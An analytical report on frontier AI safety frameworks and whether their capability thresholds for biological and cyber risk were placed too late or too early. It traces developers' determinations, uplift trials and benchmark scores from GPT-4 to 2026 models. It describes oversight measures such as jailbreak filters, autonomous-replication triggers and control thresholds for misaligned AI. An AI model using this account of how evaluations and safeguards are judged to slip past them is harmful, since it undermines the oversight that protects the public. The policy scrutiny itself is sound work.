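# Are AI capability thresholds set where current models already sit?

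## What is a capability threshold, and how can it be badly placed?

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's own policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards, a pause or a report. The ability might be helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or doing AI research without human researchers. Developers publish their thresholds in policies called safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Lawmakers have since built on these frameworks.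 California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define tiers of risk.

Critics agree that many capability thresholds are badly placed, but some think the thresholds come too late to change anything, while others think models cross them so early that crossing them means nothing.

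### From threat to safeguard

The basic rule is that if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place before releasing it or, for the gravest abilities, before training it any further. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, splits this rule into two thresholds applied in order. The first is whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if there were no safeguards. If it does, the second is whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough for release or further training. The dispute over placement is mostly about the first threshold.

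Anthropic's biology threshold is a good example because the company has described each step in setting it. Anthropic started with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause the harm, how they would do it, and where an AI system would help them. The people in this threat model have a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, and want to make and use a known type of weapon but lack the skill. Anthropic therefore set the threshold at the point where a model can significantly help such people obtain and deploy a weapon.

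METR lists three kinds of test for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model: trials of uplift (how much further novices get with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have), attempts to have the model automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. None of these tests involves making a weapon, so staff have to reason from proxies to a determination, the developer's published judgment that the model is below, at or above the threshold.

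An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it was sufficiently far from the threshold, or if the company had put the next set of safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need more. From October 2024, the company also had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it failed to make that case, the model moved up a level even if nobody had shown it to be dangerous. Anthropic applied this cannot-rule-out standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A determination can also rest on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared its AI-research threshold met because of the models it expected to build.

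Crossing the biology threshold triggered protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current edition, lists filters for dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. In the threat model, the danger comes from large numbers of novices, so Anthropic worried more about a universal jailbreak, a single trick that removes a model's protections for anyone who copies it, than about theft. In May 2025 it therefore excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop.

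### Three schemes and a cruder measure

OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the same pattern under other names. The table gives their wording as METR recorded it in December 2025, and Anthropic's from the July 2026 edition. Every row is about biology so that the rows are comparable.

| Scheme | Names of the levels | The lower biology line | What crossing requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to February 2026 | AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on), which capability thresholds trigger | Significant help to people with basic technical training | ASL-3 safeguards before release |
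| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Four thresholds: non-novel chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | The same help, for weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | High: meaningful help to novices in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
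| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm at severe scale | Stronger security for the model's weights and limits on misuse |

Anthropic has changed the meaning of "AI Safety Level" twice. In 2023 the term described both a class of models and the protections for them. From October 2024 it meant only the protections, and since February 2026 it has meant only protections the company already runs. For more capable future models, Anthropic prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make, saying that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid.

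A compute threshold is based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, not on what the model can do. Legal duties begin above a stated total, such as 10^25 in the EU's AI Act or 10^26 in California's SB 53. This is practical because a developer can work out the number before training starts, and nobody has to argue about what a novice could do with the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that more computation has so far gone along with more ability, but considers a compute threshold at best a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

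The Forum also discusses risk thresholds, which set an acceptable probability for a given amount of harm. Aviation regulators use this approach when they limit catastrophic failures per flight hour. They have decades of accident data, but AI developers have nothing comparable. Capability thresholds are a compromise because they are more directly related to the danger than a FLOP count and easier to measure than the probability of a disaster.

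### Binding, lead time and buffer

A threshold binds only if crossing it makes the developer act differently than it otherwise would have. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, the first edition of Anthropic's policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it declines to follow those recommendations unconditionally while rivals do not. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead. Crossing some thresholds therefore triggers less than it once did, although the protections for the biology threshold remain.

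Outsiders can't easily tell whether a threshold has ever constrained a company, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it. Anthropic says one success of its older policy was that it forced work on safeguards. That is evidence that the policy constrained the company, though Anthropic has an interest in saying so.

Lead time is the time between a model crossing a threshold and the point at which the harm that threshold guards against becomes possible. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer needs six months to build its safeguards.

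| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | Tests put the developer's newest model below the threshold |
| 0 | Further training carries the model over it |
| 2 | The next round of tests reveals the crossing, and the developer publishes its determination |
| 8 | The new safeguards are working |
| 12 | An attacker with access to the developer's newest model could cause the harm |

In this example, the lead time is twelve months. The developer takes two months to notice that a model has crossed the threshold and six to build the safeguards, which leaves four to spare. A threshold comes too late when the lead time is shorter than the time needed for both steps, here eight months. It comes too early when the lead time is so much longer that the safeguards block legitimate biologists and frustrate staff for years before there is anything to stop. The point at which a threshold becomes too late is fairly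 sharp, but how early is too early depends on how much of that burden is acceptable.

Neither can be observed directly, because no one announces when a harm becomes possible. The evidence is indirect: how quickly one determination followed another, whether safeguards were ready at the time, and how many models crossed a threshold without any sign of the danger it was meant to mark.

A buffer is a deliberate gap between the level that triggers action and the level judged dangerous. Developers measure it in ability or in the computation used to produce that ability, and how much time it provides depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The buffer was meant partly to cover growth between tests, since the company was to run a full assessment after every fourfold increase in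 effective compute.

Converting that buffer into months requires a growth rate, and the current policy includes an illustrative one, in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate a sixfold buffer lasts 12 × log 6 / log 9 months, or just under ten. In the same passage, a doubling of the pace of progress means 81-fold growth in a year, which would shorten the buffer to just under five months. The developer in the timeline above needs eight months, so the same threshold would be well placed at the first rate and too late at the second.

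Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) concedes on its policy updates page that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It says its techniques could not support confident predictions of that kind, so it relied on rough ones. It judged the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving smoothly with scale.

### The two charges

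One criticism of capability thresholds is that they sit just above current models and so take effect too late. The strongest argument for this is that tests show only what the testers managed to get out of a model, and later users may get more. A developer is therefore likely to find out that a model has crossed a threshold only after it has done so, when the safeguards may not exist and every month of delay costs the developer money.

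In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer review five frameworks and argue that all of them allow too little for tests that miss a dangerous ability. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, though the three write for themselves and not for the institute. OpenAI's framework of December 2023, for example, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that the company could not know that a 1.5-fold increase would never take a model past a threshold. They also doubt that developers can produce working safeguards within months of needing them.

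SaferAI, a nonprofit that applies the methods of older hazardous industries to AI, scored twelve frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. They also want developers to specify protections in advance, where many now only promise to develop them.

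A blunter accusation is that developers draw each line one step above their newest model. This can be checked against the dates of models and determinations. Developers could follow this pattern without bad faith. The EU's code requires signatories to define at least one tier of risk that the model has not reached, so a developer that complies will always have a line above its newest model, and the question is how far above. A separate complaint concerns how much risk a line permits. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged that Anthropic's thresholds at the time probably allowed more risk than the top of the report's yardstick range, which was 0.01% a year before any safeguards.

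The opposite worry is that thresholds are set too low, so models cross them immediately. If every new model crosses a threshold, crossing it doesn't help anyone identify the dangerous ones. Reviewers spend their time on harmless systems, and after false alarms a company has a defensible reason to raise the threshold.

Compute thresholds receive most of this criticism. Citing a 2024 paper by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, the Frontier Model Forum warns that such a threshold may require evaluators to assess many large models with only benign abilities, while missing a small, dangerous model that falls below it.

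Precautionary triggers for particular abilities draw the same complaint, in one case from the company that set the trigger. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated early signs of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this trigger with a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3. The Forum's members and Anthropic all save money when thresholds rise, which is a good reason to check their complaint against the models before accepting it.

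The criticisms that thresholds are too low and too high contradict each other only if they concern the same threshold at the same time. A FLOP threshold may cover dozens of harmless models while, in the same year, a threshold for automated research is so high that its developer has too few months to act once a model reaches it.

A threshold can become too low or too high over time, depending partly on what the developer compares its model with. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Because that baseline is fixed while models improve, every serious model eventually crosses the threshold, which then begins to look too low. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead consider what a model adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum calls the danger of this method "risk creep". Each release offers only slightly more than its rivals already do, so no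 model crosses the threshold even as the help available to a would-be attacker keeps growing.

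## Were models repeatedly judged just below the threshold before mid-2025?

From September 2023, when the first safety framework came out, until May 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found that any of its models had crossed a threshold requiring stronger safeguards, although the models improved a great deal. Much of the argument that thresholds take effect too late is based on these findings. Since May 2025, models have crossed thresholds.

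### The determinations, from GPT-4 to o3

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical on each of four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and autonomy, which covers a model's ability to replicate or improve itself. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, so High was the threshold that could block a release. For CBRN, Medium meant giving real help to experts. High meant enabling anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, to create a threat, or enabling an expert to develop a new one. OpenAI called the levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

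Models started well short of High. GPT-4 gave biology experts and students at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive, in a January 2024 test reported in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). That August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for everything except persuasion in its *GPT-4o System Card* (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks). It raised CBRN to Medium with o1-preview in September and kept it there in the *o1 System Card* (2024). Autonomy reached Medium in the *o3-mini System Card* in January 2025, and cybersecurity did so in the *Deep Research System Card* a month later. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, was OpenAI's last before the first crossings of the High threshold.

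Anthropic had only one threshold to report on, the one between ASL-2 and ASL-3. It released all its models under ASL-2 until May 2025, according to its announcement that month, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*. The fullest account of a determination before then is Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025. Claude 3, released in March 2024, had tripped none of the harder CBRN tests, but Anthropic forecast a 30% chance that it would trip at least one within three months. That figure comes from *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a 2024 post by an employee of the funder Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity.

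Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, three months after it unveiled Gemini 1.5, so it had no threshold to judge that model against at launch. The argument that models were repeatedly judged just below the threshold is mostly about the other two companies.

| Date | Model | Line that required more | Result | Developer's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | ASL-3 | Below | 30% chance of tripping a harder test within three months, as reported in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* |
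| June and October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its "new" version | ASL-3 | Below | Anthropic: "baseline protections" |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | High | Low in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy; Medium in persuasion | OpenAI: not sufficient "to meet our medium risk threshold" (biology) |
| December 2024 | o1 | High | Medium in CBRN and persuasion; Low in cybersecurity and autonomy | OpenAI: laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace" |
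| January 2025 | o3-mini | High | Medium in CBRN, persuasion and autonomy; Low in cybersecurity | OpenAI: skills "that the models cannot yet replace" |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ASL-3 | Below | Anthropic: "sufficiently far away" |
| February 2025 | Deep research | High | Medium in all four | OpenAI: "on the cusp" (biology) |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | High | Below High in all three categories then tracked | OpenAI: "do not reach the High threshold" |

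Only the last rows show models just below the threshold. GPT-4o was two levels below High in biology, and over the next six months OpenAI's models moved up a level in one category after another.

Those moves to Medium were real crossings, but they did not oblige OpenAI to do anything in particular. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the labs' safety practices, complained in an August 2024 post, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, that the Medium thresholds "don't matter at all" and the High ones were "alarmingly high". He overstates the first point a little. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for o1, and said it focused on CBRN and persuasion partly because both had recently risen to Medium. It removed sensitive CBRN material from training data, wrote new refusal policies and stepped up enforcement against misuse. But OpenAI could have released the model without any of these measures.

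### Deep research, February 2025

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI built it on an early version of its o3 model. OpenAI reported that several biology tests showed its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would meet its High threshold. The company expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future" and was putting more into safeguards and harder tests.

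Deep research scored close to expert level on knowledge and well short of it on laboratory work. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, a version without safety training got 62%, above both the average human score and GPT-4o's 41%. On a test of tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how people pick up by working in a field, deep research reached 72%, while a consensus of experts reached 80%. A third test gave the model published lab protocols with serious errors added, described the failed result and asked for a fix in the model's own words. Deep research got 28%, compared with a median of 42% among 19 scientists with PhDs and lab experience.

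OpenAI also had biosecurity experts from the firm Signature Science test the model on 31 scenarios for designing new biological threats. They rated none of the scenarios High, though they found the model clearly better than o1 at connecting scattered knowledge. Another group of experts concluded that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by the model. "Fully" sets a demanding standard, because OpenAI's definition of High required only meaningfully improved assistance that enables a person with basic training, and a model could arguably provide that while leaving gaps for the person to fill.

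OpenAI's stated reasons for rating its models below High changed quickly. In December 2024, it argued that o1 was below High because making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that models cannot replace. That argument would have kept any text-only model below High, whatever its score. Eight weeks later, the o3-mini card repeated the sentence about laboratory skills with "yet" added. Less than four weeks after that, the deep research summary left the argument out and warned that models could cross the threshold.

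### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

Anthropic's main evidence on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an uplift trial in which participants had twelve hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the test group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had preregistered that an average score of 80% in the test group would indicate ASL-3 capability.

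Participants recruited through the company Sepal scored an average of 24% without Claude and 50% with it. Anthropic's own staff averaged 27% and 57%, and one of them reached 91% with Claude. The average uplift was about 2.1 times in both groups. Based on its threat analysis, Anthropic took an uplift of 2.8 times or less as a sign that risk was acceptable, and five times or more as a sign of significant additional risk. A fivefold uplift was impossible in this trial, because five times 24% is more than full marks. An uplift of 2.8 times would have required averages of about 67% for the Sepal group and 76% for the staff, which are 17 and 19 points above their actual scores. Every plan, with or without Claude, contained at least one critical failure.

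The other biology tests gave less comfort:

| Test | What would count against the model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task in 13 steps, done by the model as an agent | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out, over 80% rules it in | 69.7% |
| Virology questions with images | Consistent expert level in every subfield | Above the human baseline |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | Beat experts on 17 of 33 |
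| Four tasks from LAB-Bench | Human level or better on all four | Anthropic no longer counted the test as able to rule out ASL-3 |

The determination therefore relied on the planning trial and on Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days and found critical errors that would have prevented real success. Anthropic's March 2025 wording of the cannot-rule-out standard required that a model be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible ways of improving a finished model. Anthropic decided that Claude 3.7 Sonnet met this test and was "sufficiently far away" from ASL-3. In the same system card, it wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, so "sufficiently far" could evidently mean less than one model generation away.

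This near miss changed the company's plans. According to Anthropic's later report on its ASL-3 protections, it decided after the launch to apply them to its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. In *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the system card as good news for the moment, but said the "danger zone" was approaching rapidly.

### Did the line move with the models?

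The charge built on this record has three steps:

1. Each generation of models was much stronger than the one before.
2. Developers judged each generation to be below the threshold that would have required more of them.
3. A threshold that stays put should not remain just out of reach of models improving this fast, so either the threshold or the judgment was moving along with them.

The clearest evidence that models improved fast comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI tested its models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string.

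| Model | School-level challenges solved | College-level | Professional-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1, December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| Deep research without browsing, February 2025 | 82% | 55% | 47% |

GPT-4o had ten attempts at each challenge and the other models had twelve, and OpenAI revised the set of challenges during that period, but neither change accounts for a rise from 1% to 47%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, OpenAI's models went from 19% to 68% over the same six months, partly because the tools around the model improved.

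Biology capabilities rose less evenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the planning trial, on the virology questions with images, and on the weapons knowledge questions, where both far outperformed novices. Much of what alarmed Anthropic in February 2025 was already present in the October model. Also, not every release was a new generation. METR found no significant gain in autonomous abilities from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and o1 did slightly worse than o1-preview on the capture-the-flag challenges. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, so the April judgment that o3 was below the threshold was largely a second judgment of the same model.

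The run of "below" findings is weaker evidence of drifting thresholds than it seems, because a fixed threshold above the current models would also produce only "below" findings until a model first crossed it. The number of findings depends mainly on how often a company releases something, and OpenAI published three in the twelve weeks between early December 2024 and late February 2025.

The quality of each judgment matters more. In a MIRI paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) stress that no test can prove a model lacks an ability, and OpenAI called its own results a lower bound on capability. Developers therefore have to infer from failed attempts that a model is below a threshold, which leaves them room to favor one conclusion.

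The Open Philanthropy employee argued that OpenAI had leaned too far with o1-preview. A test supports a finding of "below High", on this account, only if it is clearly easier than helping a real novice and the model clearly fails it. OpenAI relied on three multiple-choice tests as stand-ins for laboratory skill:

- On ProtocolQA, which asks for the error in a lab protocol, the final o1-preview scored 81%. Human experts using the internet had scored about 79%.
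- On a test of tacit knowledge, a near-final version scored 69%, and OpenAI gave no expert score to compare it with.
- Only on a test about planning DNA cloning did the model clearly trail experts, with 39% against 60%. That test was so hard, and so remote from bench work, that failing it said little about novices.

The post's conclusion was that nobody could tell from these results whether o1-preview was High, perhaps including OpenAI.

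By December 2024, OpenAI had turned the ProtocolQA questions into open-ended ones, which are harder, and no model reached the median expert. A model family that had matched experts on the multiple-choice version in September was now comfortably behind them on much the same material. The new version looks like better measurement, because a multiple-choice test on which a model already equals experts can no longer separate "below" from "above", and a novice at the bench does not get a list of answers to choose from. OpenAI also recruited 19 scientists to set a new human baseline and began to publish expert scores for the tacit-knowledge test, which met part of the criticism. However, the change also restored the gap between models and experts, which fits the suspicion that OpenAI adjusted its judgment as its models improved.

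### The rival explanation: fixed thresholds, rising models

The other explanation is that developers wrote their thresholds in 2023 and 2024, well above the models of the time, and left them there while the models improved. If the thresholds or the judgments were shifting with the models, developers should have raised their definitions as models came close, the margin should have stayed roughly constant, and the first crossing should have kept moving later. If the thresholds were fixed, the definitions should have stayed the same, the margins should have shrunk, and a crossing should have come soon after the developer said one was near.

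The wording of the central biology threshold remained stable. In December 2023, OpenAI's High threshold concerned a person with basic training in a relevant field, and it still concerned novices after the company revised its framework in April 2025. Anthropic defined its biology threshold in the same words in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card and in the policy edition that took effect at the end of March 2025. It had adopted those words in October 2024 to replace a vaguer reference to a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. It is hard to say whether the new definition was higher or lower than the old one, but Anthropic did not change it as its models approached it. Anthropic also measured uplift against the tools of 2023, so the baseline did not rise with each release.

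Other thresholds did move, mostly in the developers' favour. Anthropic dropped autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3 in October 2024. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and counted the design of new biological threats only at the Critical level, whereas the 2023 version had put help to experts with any novel threat at High. OpenAI's published tests give little sign that a model was about to cross either of the old High thresholds. The 2023 framework set High for persuasion at the effectiveness of a "country-wide change agent", while models from GPT-4o to deep research were rated more persuasive than 80 to 90% of the people they were compared with. OpenAI had also said in February that its persuasion tests missed much of what matters in real influence campaigns, such as repeated exposure. On new biological threats, Signature Science's testers rated none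 of o1's 34 scenarios and none of deep research's 31 High.

The gap between models' scores and the thresholds mostly shrank, as we would expect if the thresholds stayed fixed while models improved. It shrank quickly in cybersecurity and on the virology questions, but hardly at all on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, where GPT-4o had scored 67% to 69% in 2024 and deep research scored 68% without browsing and 72% with it. Outsiders can only partly check this, because OpenAI's system cards don't give the score at which a model would have counted as High, and Anthropic withheld some of its biology thresholds as too sensitive to publish.

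The timing of the first crossings best fits the view that models were approaching fixed thresholds. In February 2025, Anthropic warned of a possible crossing by its next model, which launched in May with ASL-3 protections. OpenAI also warned in February of a possible crossing in the near future. In June, its head of safety systems told Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that some successors of o3 would probably reach High. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that the company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July. A developer quietly moving its threshold would have had no reason to announce these crossings in advance.

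A less flattering explanation of the same dates is that developers under commercial pressure might have resolved close calls as "below" until their safeguards were ready. Both companies were building safeguards while they judged their models to be below the threshold, and judging a model "above" is much easier for a developer once the safeguards are ready. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the sort of close call where this could have happened, since one test was in the undecided zone and another had been retired. Nothing in the published record shows that it did. Anthropic's decision to protect its next model before it had proof that the protection was needed is evidence against this explanation.

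A threshold that never moves can still trigger too late if it was set too high to begin with. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz wrote in December 2023 that the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high, before OpenAI had used them on any new model. Whether thresholds were too high in this sense depends on whether the models judged below them were already dangerous. For the closest case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best published evidence is the planning trial, in which the model roughly doubled people's scores but nobody produced a plan that would have worked.

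## What happened when models reached the biology and cyber thresholds?

The run of findings that models were below the thresholds ended on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections switched on. By September 2026, OpenAI had treated several models as High in biology or cybersecurity and had rated one Critical in cybersecurity. The thresholds have therefore taken effect, but whether they did so in time depends on what protections each developer had ready when the rating came.

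| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's determination | State of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's biology threshold | Undecided, so Anthropic applied ASL-3 | Running at launch |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High in biology | High as a precaution | Running at launch |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google's lower CBRN level | May have reached the alert that precedes the level | Google adds some protections before a model reaches a level |
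| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High in cybersecurity | Cannot rule out High | Running at launch |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, in development | OpenAI's Critical in cybersecurity | Cannot rule out Critical | Incomplete, so OpenAI paused some work |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical in cybersecurity | Critical | Sufficient for release, in OpenAI's judgment |

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

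Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before deciding whether the model needed them, and described this as a precaution that its policy allowed. But the policy's cannot-rule-out standard required ASL-3 for any model that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold, which seems to describe Opus 4. Anthropic kept the right to relax the protections if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

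Anthropic's filters check questions and answers as they pass, which takes extra computing power, and they sometimes block harmless requests. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Because the weights take up so much space, the limit would make them slow to copy and give Anthropic longer to notice a theft. Any company would guard property that valuable even without a threshold. The filters are better evidence that the threshold changed what Anthropic did, since they target one narrow class of questions and bring in no revenue.

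Anthropic had its safeguards running in time, but it also decided how much protection was enough. Its policy required robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, a phrase with several reasonable readings. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company took this to mean identifying the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain such a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way. The company rejected stricter readings, such as a duty to block every path, and admitted that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little guidance.

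That reading is defensible because no safeguard stops everything. But Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security requirement in the same month, and the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused it of retreat. When a developer interprets and amends its own requirement in the month it first applies, outsiders have little way to tell whether the developer is ready or has only declared itself ready.

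### ChatGPT agent and Gemini Deep Think, summer 2025

OpenAI followed eight weeks later with ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research's long web searches with a browser that the model controls and a terminal for running code. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated the launch as High in biology but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

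Scores had hardly changed since o3. The agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions with images. It scored highest of the models tested at repairing faulty lab protocols, but still below the experts' median of 42%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found it roughly level with o3 except on tasks where it helps to find and combine many sources. On ten very hard questions of that kind, which SecureBio picked because o3 usually failed them, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who each spent several hours with the agent thought it would most help people who already had lab experience, but they also found errors that could set such people back by months.

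OpenAI justified the rating by arguing that its earlier models were already close to High and that several small gains can together take a model over the threshold. This reasoning guards against risk creep, in which each model adds too little to count as a crossing. But if OpenAI could not rule out High for the agent in July, it is hard to see how it had ruled it out in April for o3, which had nearly the same scores. Web search does not explain the difference, because deep research already had it in February.

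The safeguards may have changed more than the model did. In June, OpenAI had outlined the extra safeguards, testing and security controls it was adding as its models approached the High threshold. The dates fit the suspicion that developers wait until their safeguards are ready before declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, though nothing published proves it.

After the July rating, OpenAI could no longer argue that its models lacked the ability to do severe harm, and had to argue instead that its safeguards would hold. An outside analysis, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, describes these safeguards as "load-bearing" for the first time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting before it had proof. In August, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same biology rating.

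Google DeepMind gives its tests an alert threshold, which flags that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing. Google had judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below every such level. In August 2025 it reported that a stronger version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, might have reached the alert threshold for the lower CBRN level, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. The alert came before any declared crossing, as intended. However, Google DeepMind (2025) applies some protections before a model reaches a level, so outsiders can't easily tell which ones the level itself brought about.

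### The higher biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second, higher biology threshold, mainly for novel weapons, and neither company has found a model over it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as reaching the lower threshold, for non-novel weapons. In November, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

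OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest published evidence that a model has not reached a Critical threshold. A model reaches Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction, and Astra fell short on all of them. It came closest at predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529, so there was no sign that Astra was about to cross the threshold.

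Three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI calls its pass marks preliminary. It set them after internal discussion and with advice from outside experts, including a survey of 14. Astra also fell far short on the two tests that OpenAI was retiring, scoring 0% against a pass mark of 30% on one and 11% against 90% on the other, so the change of tests did not affect the outcome. This matters because a developer that replaces its tests just as a stronger model arrives invites the suspicion that it wants a particular result.

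Models have still not been proven to reach the lower threshold. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI called Astra's High rating in biology precautionary and said that studies of novices in real laboratories might change it. Astra passed three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI thinks two of those may be saturated, meaning that models score too near the maximum for the test to tell them apart. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below the 80% mark, and refused many others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct so that safety training cannot hide an ability, which raised the score to 90%.

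### GPT-5.3-Codex and the cannot-rule-out standard

OpenAI warned of the first cyber crossing in advance, as it had in biology. In November 2025, its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* rated that coding model below High but forecast that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI then began to plan and test as though each new model could reach High. The crossing came on 5 February 2026 with another coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has the clearest account of how a developer applies the cannot-rule-out standard.

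High in cybersecurity means removing the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale. A model could do that by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of serious flaws. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that every one had required three skills. It chose a test for each:

- Capture-the-flag challenges at professional level test whether a model can find and exploit advanced weaknesses.
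- Cyber Range, a set of emulated computer networks, tests whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish.
- CVE-Bench, a public collection of flaws in web applications, tests whether it can succeed consistently.

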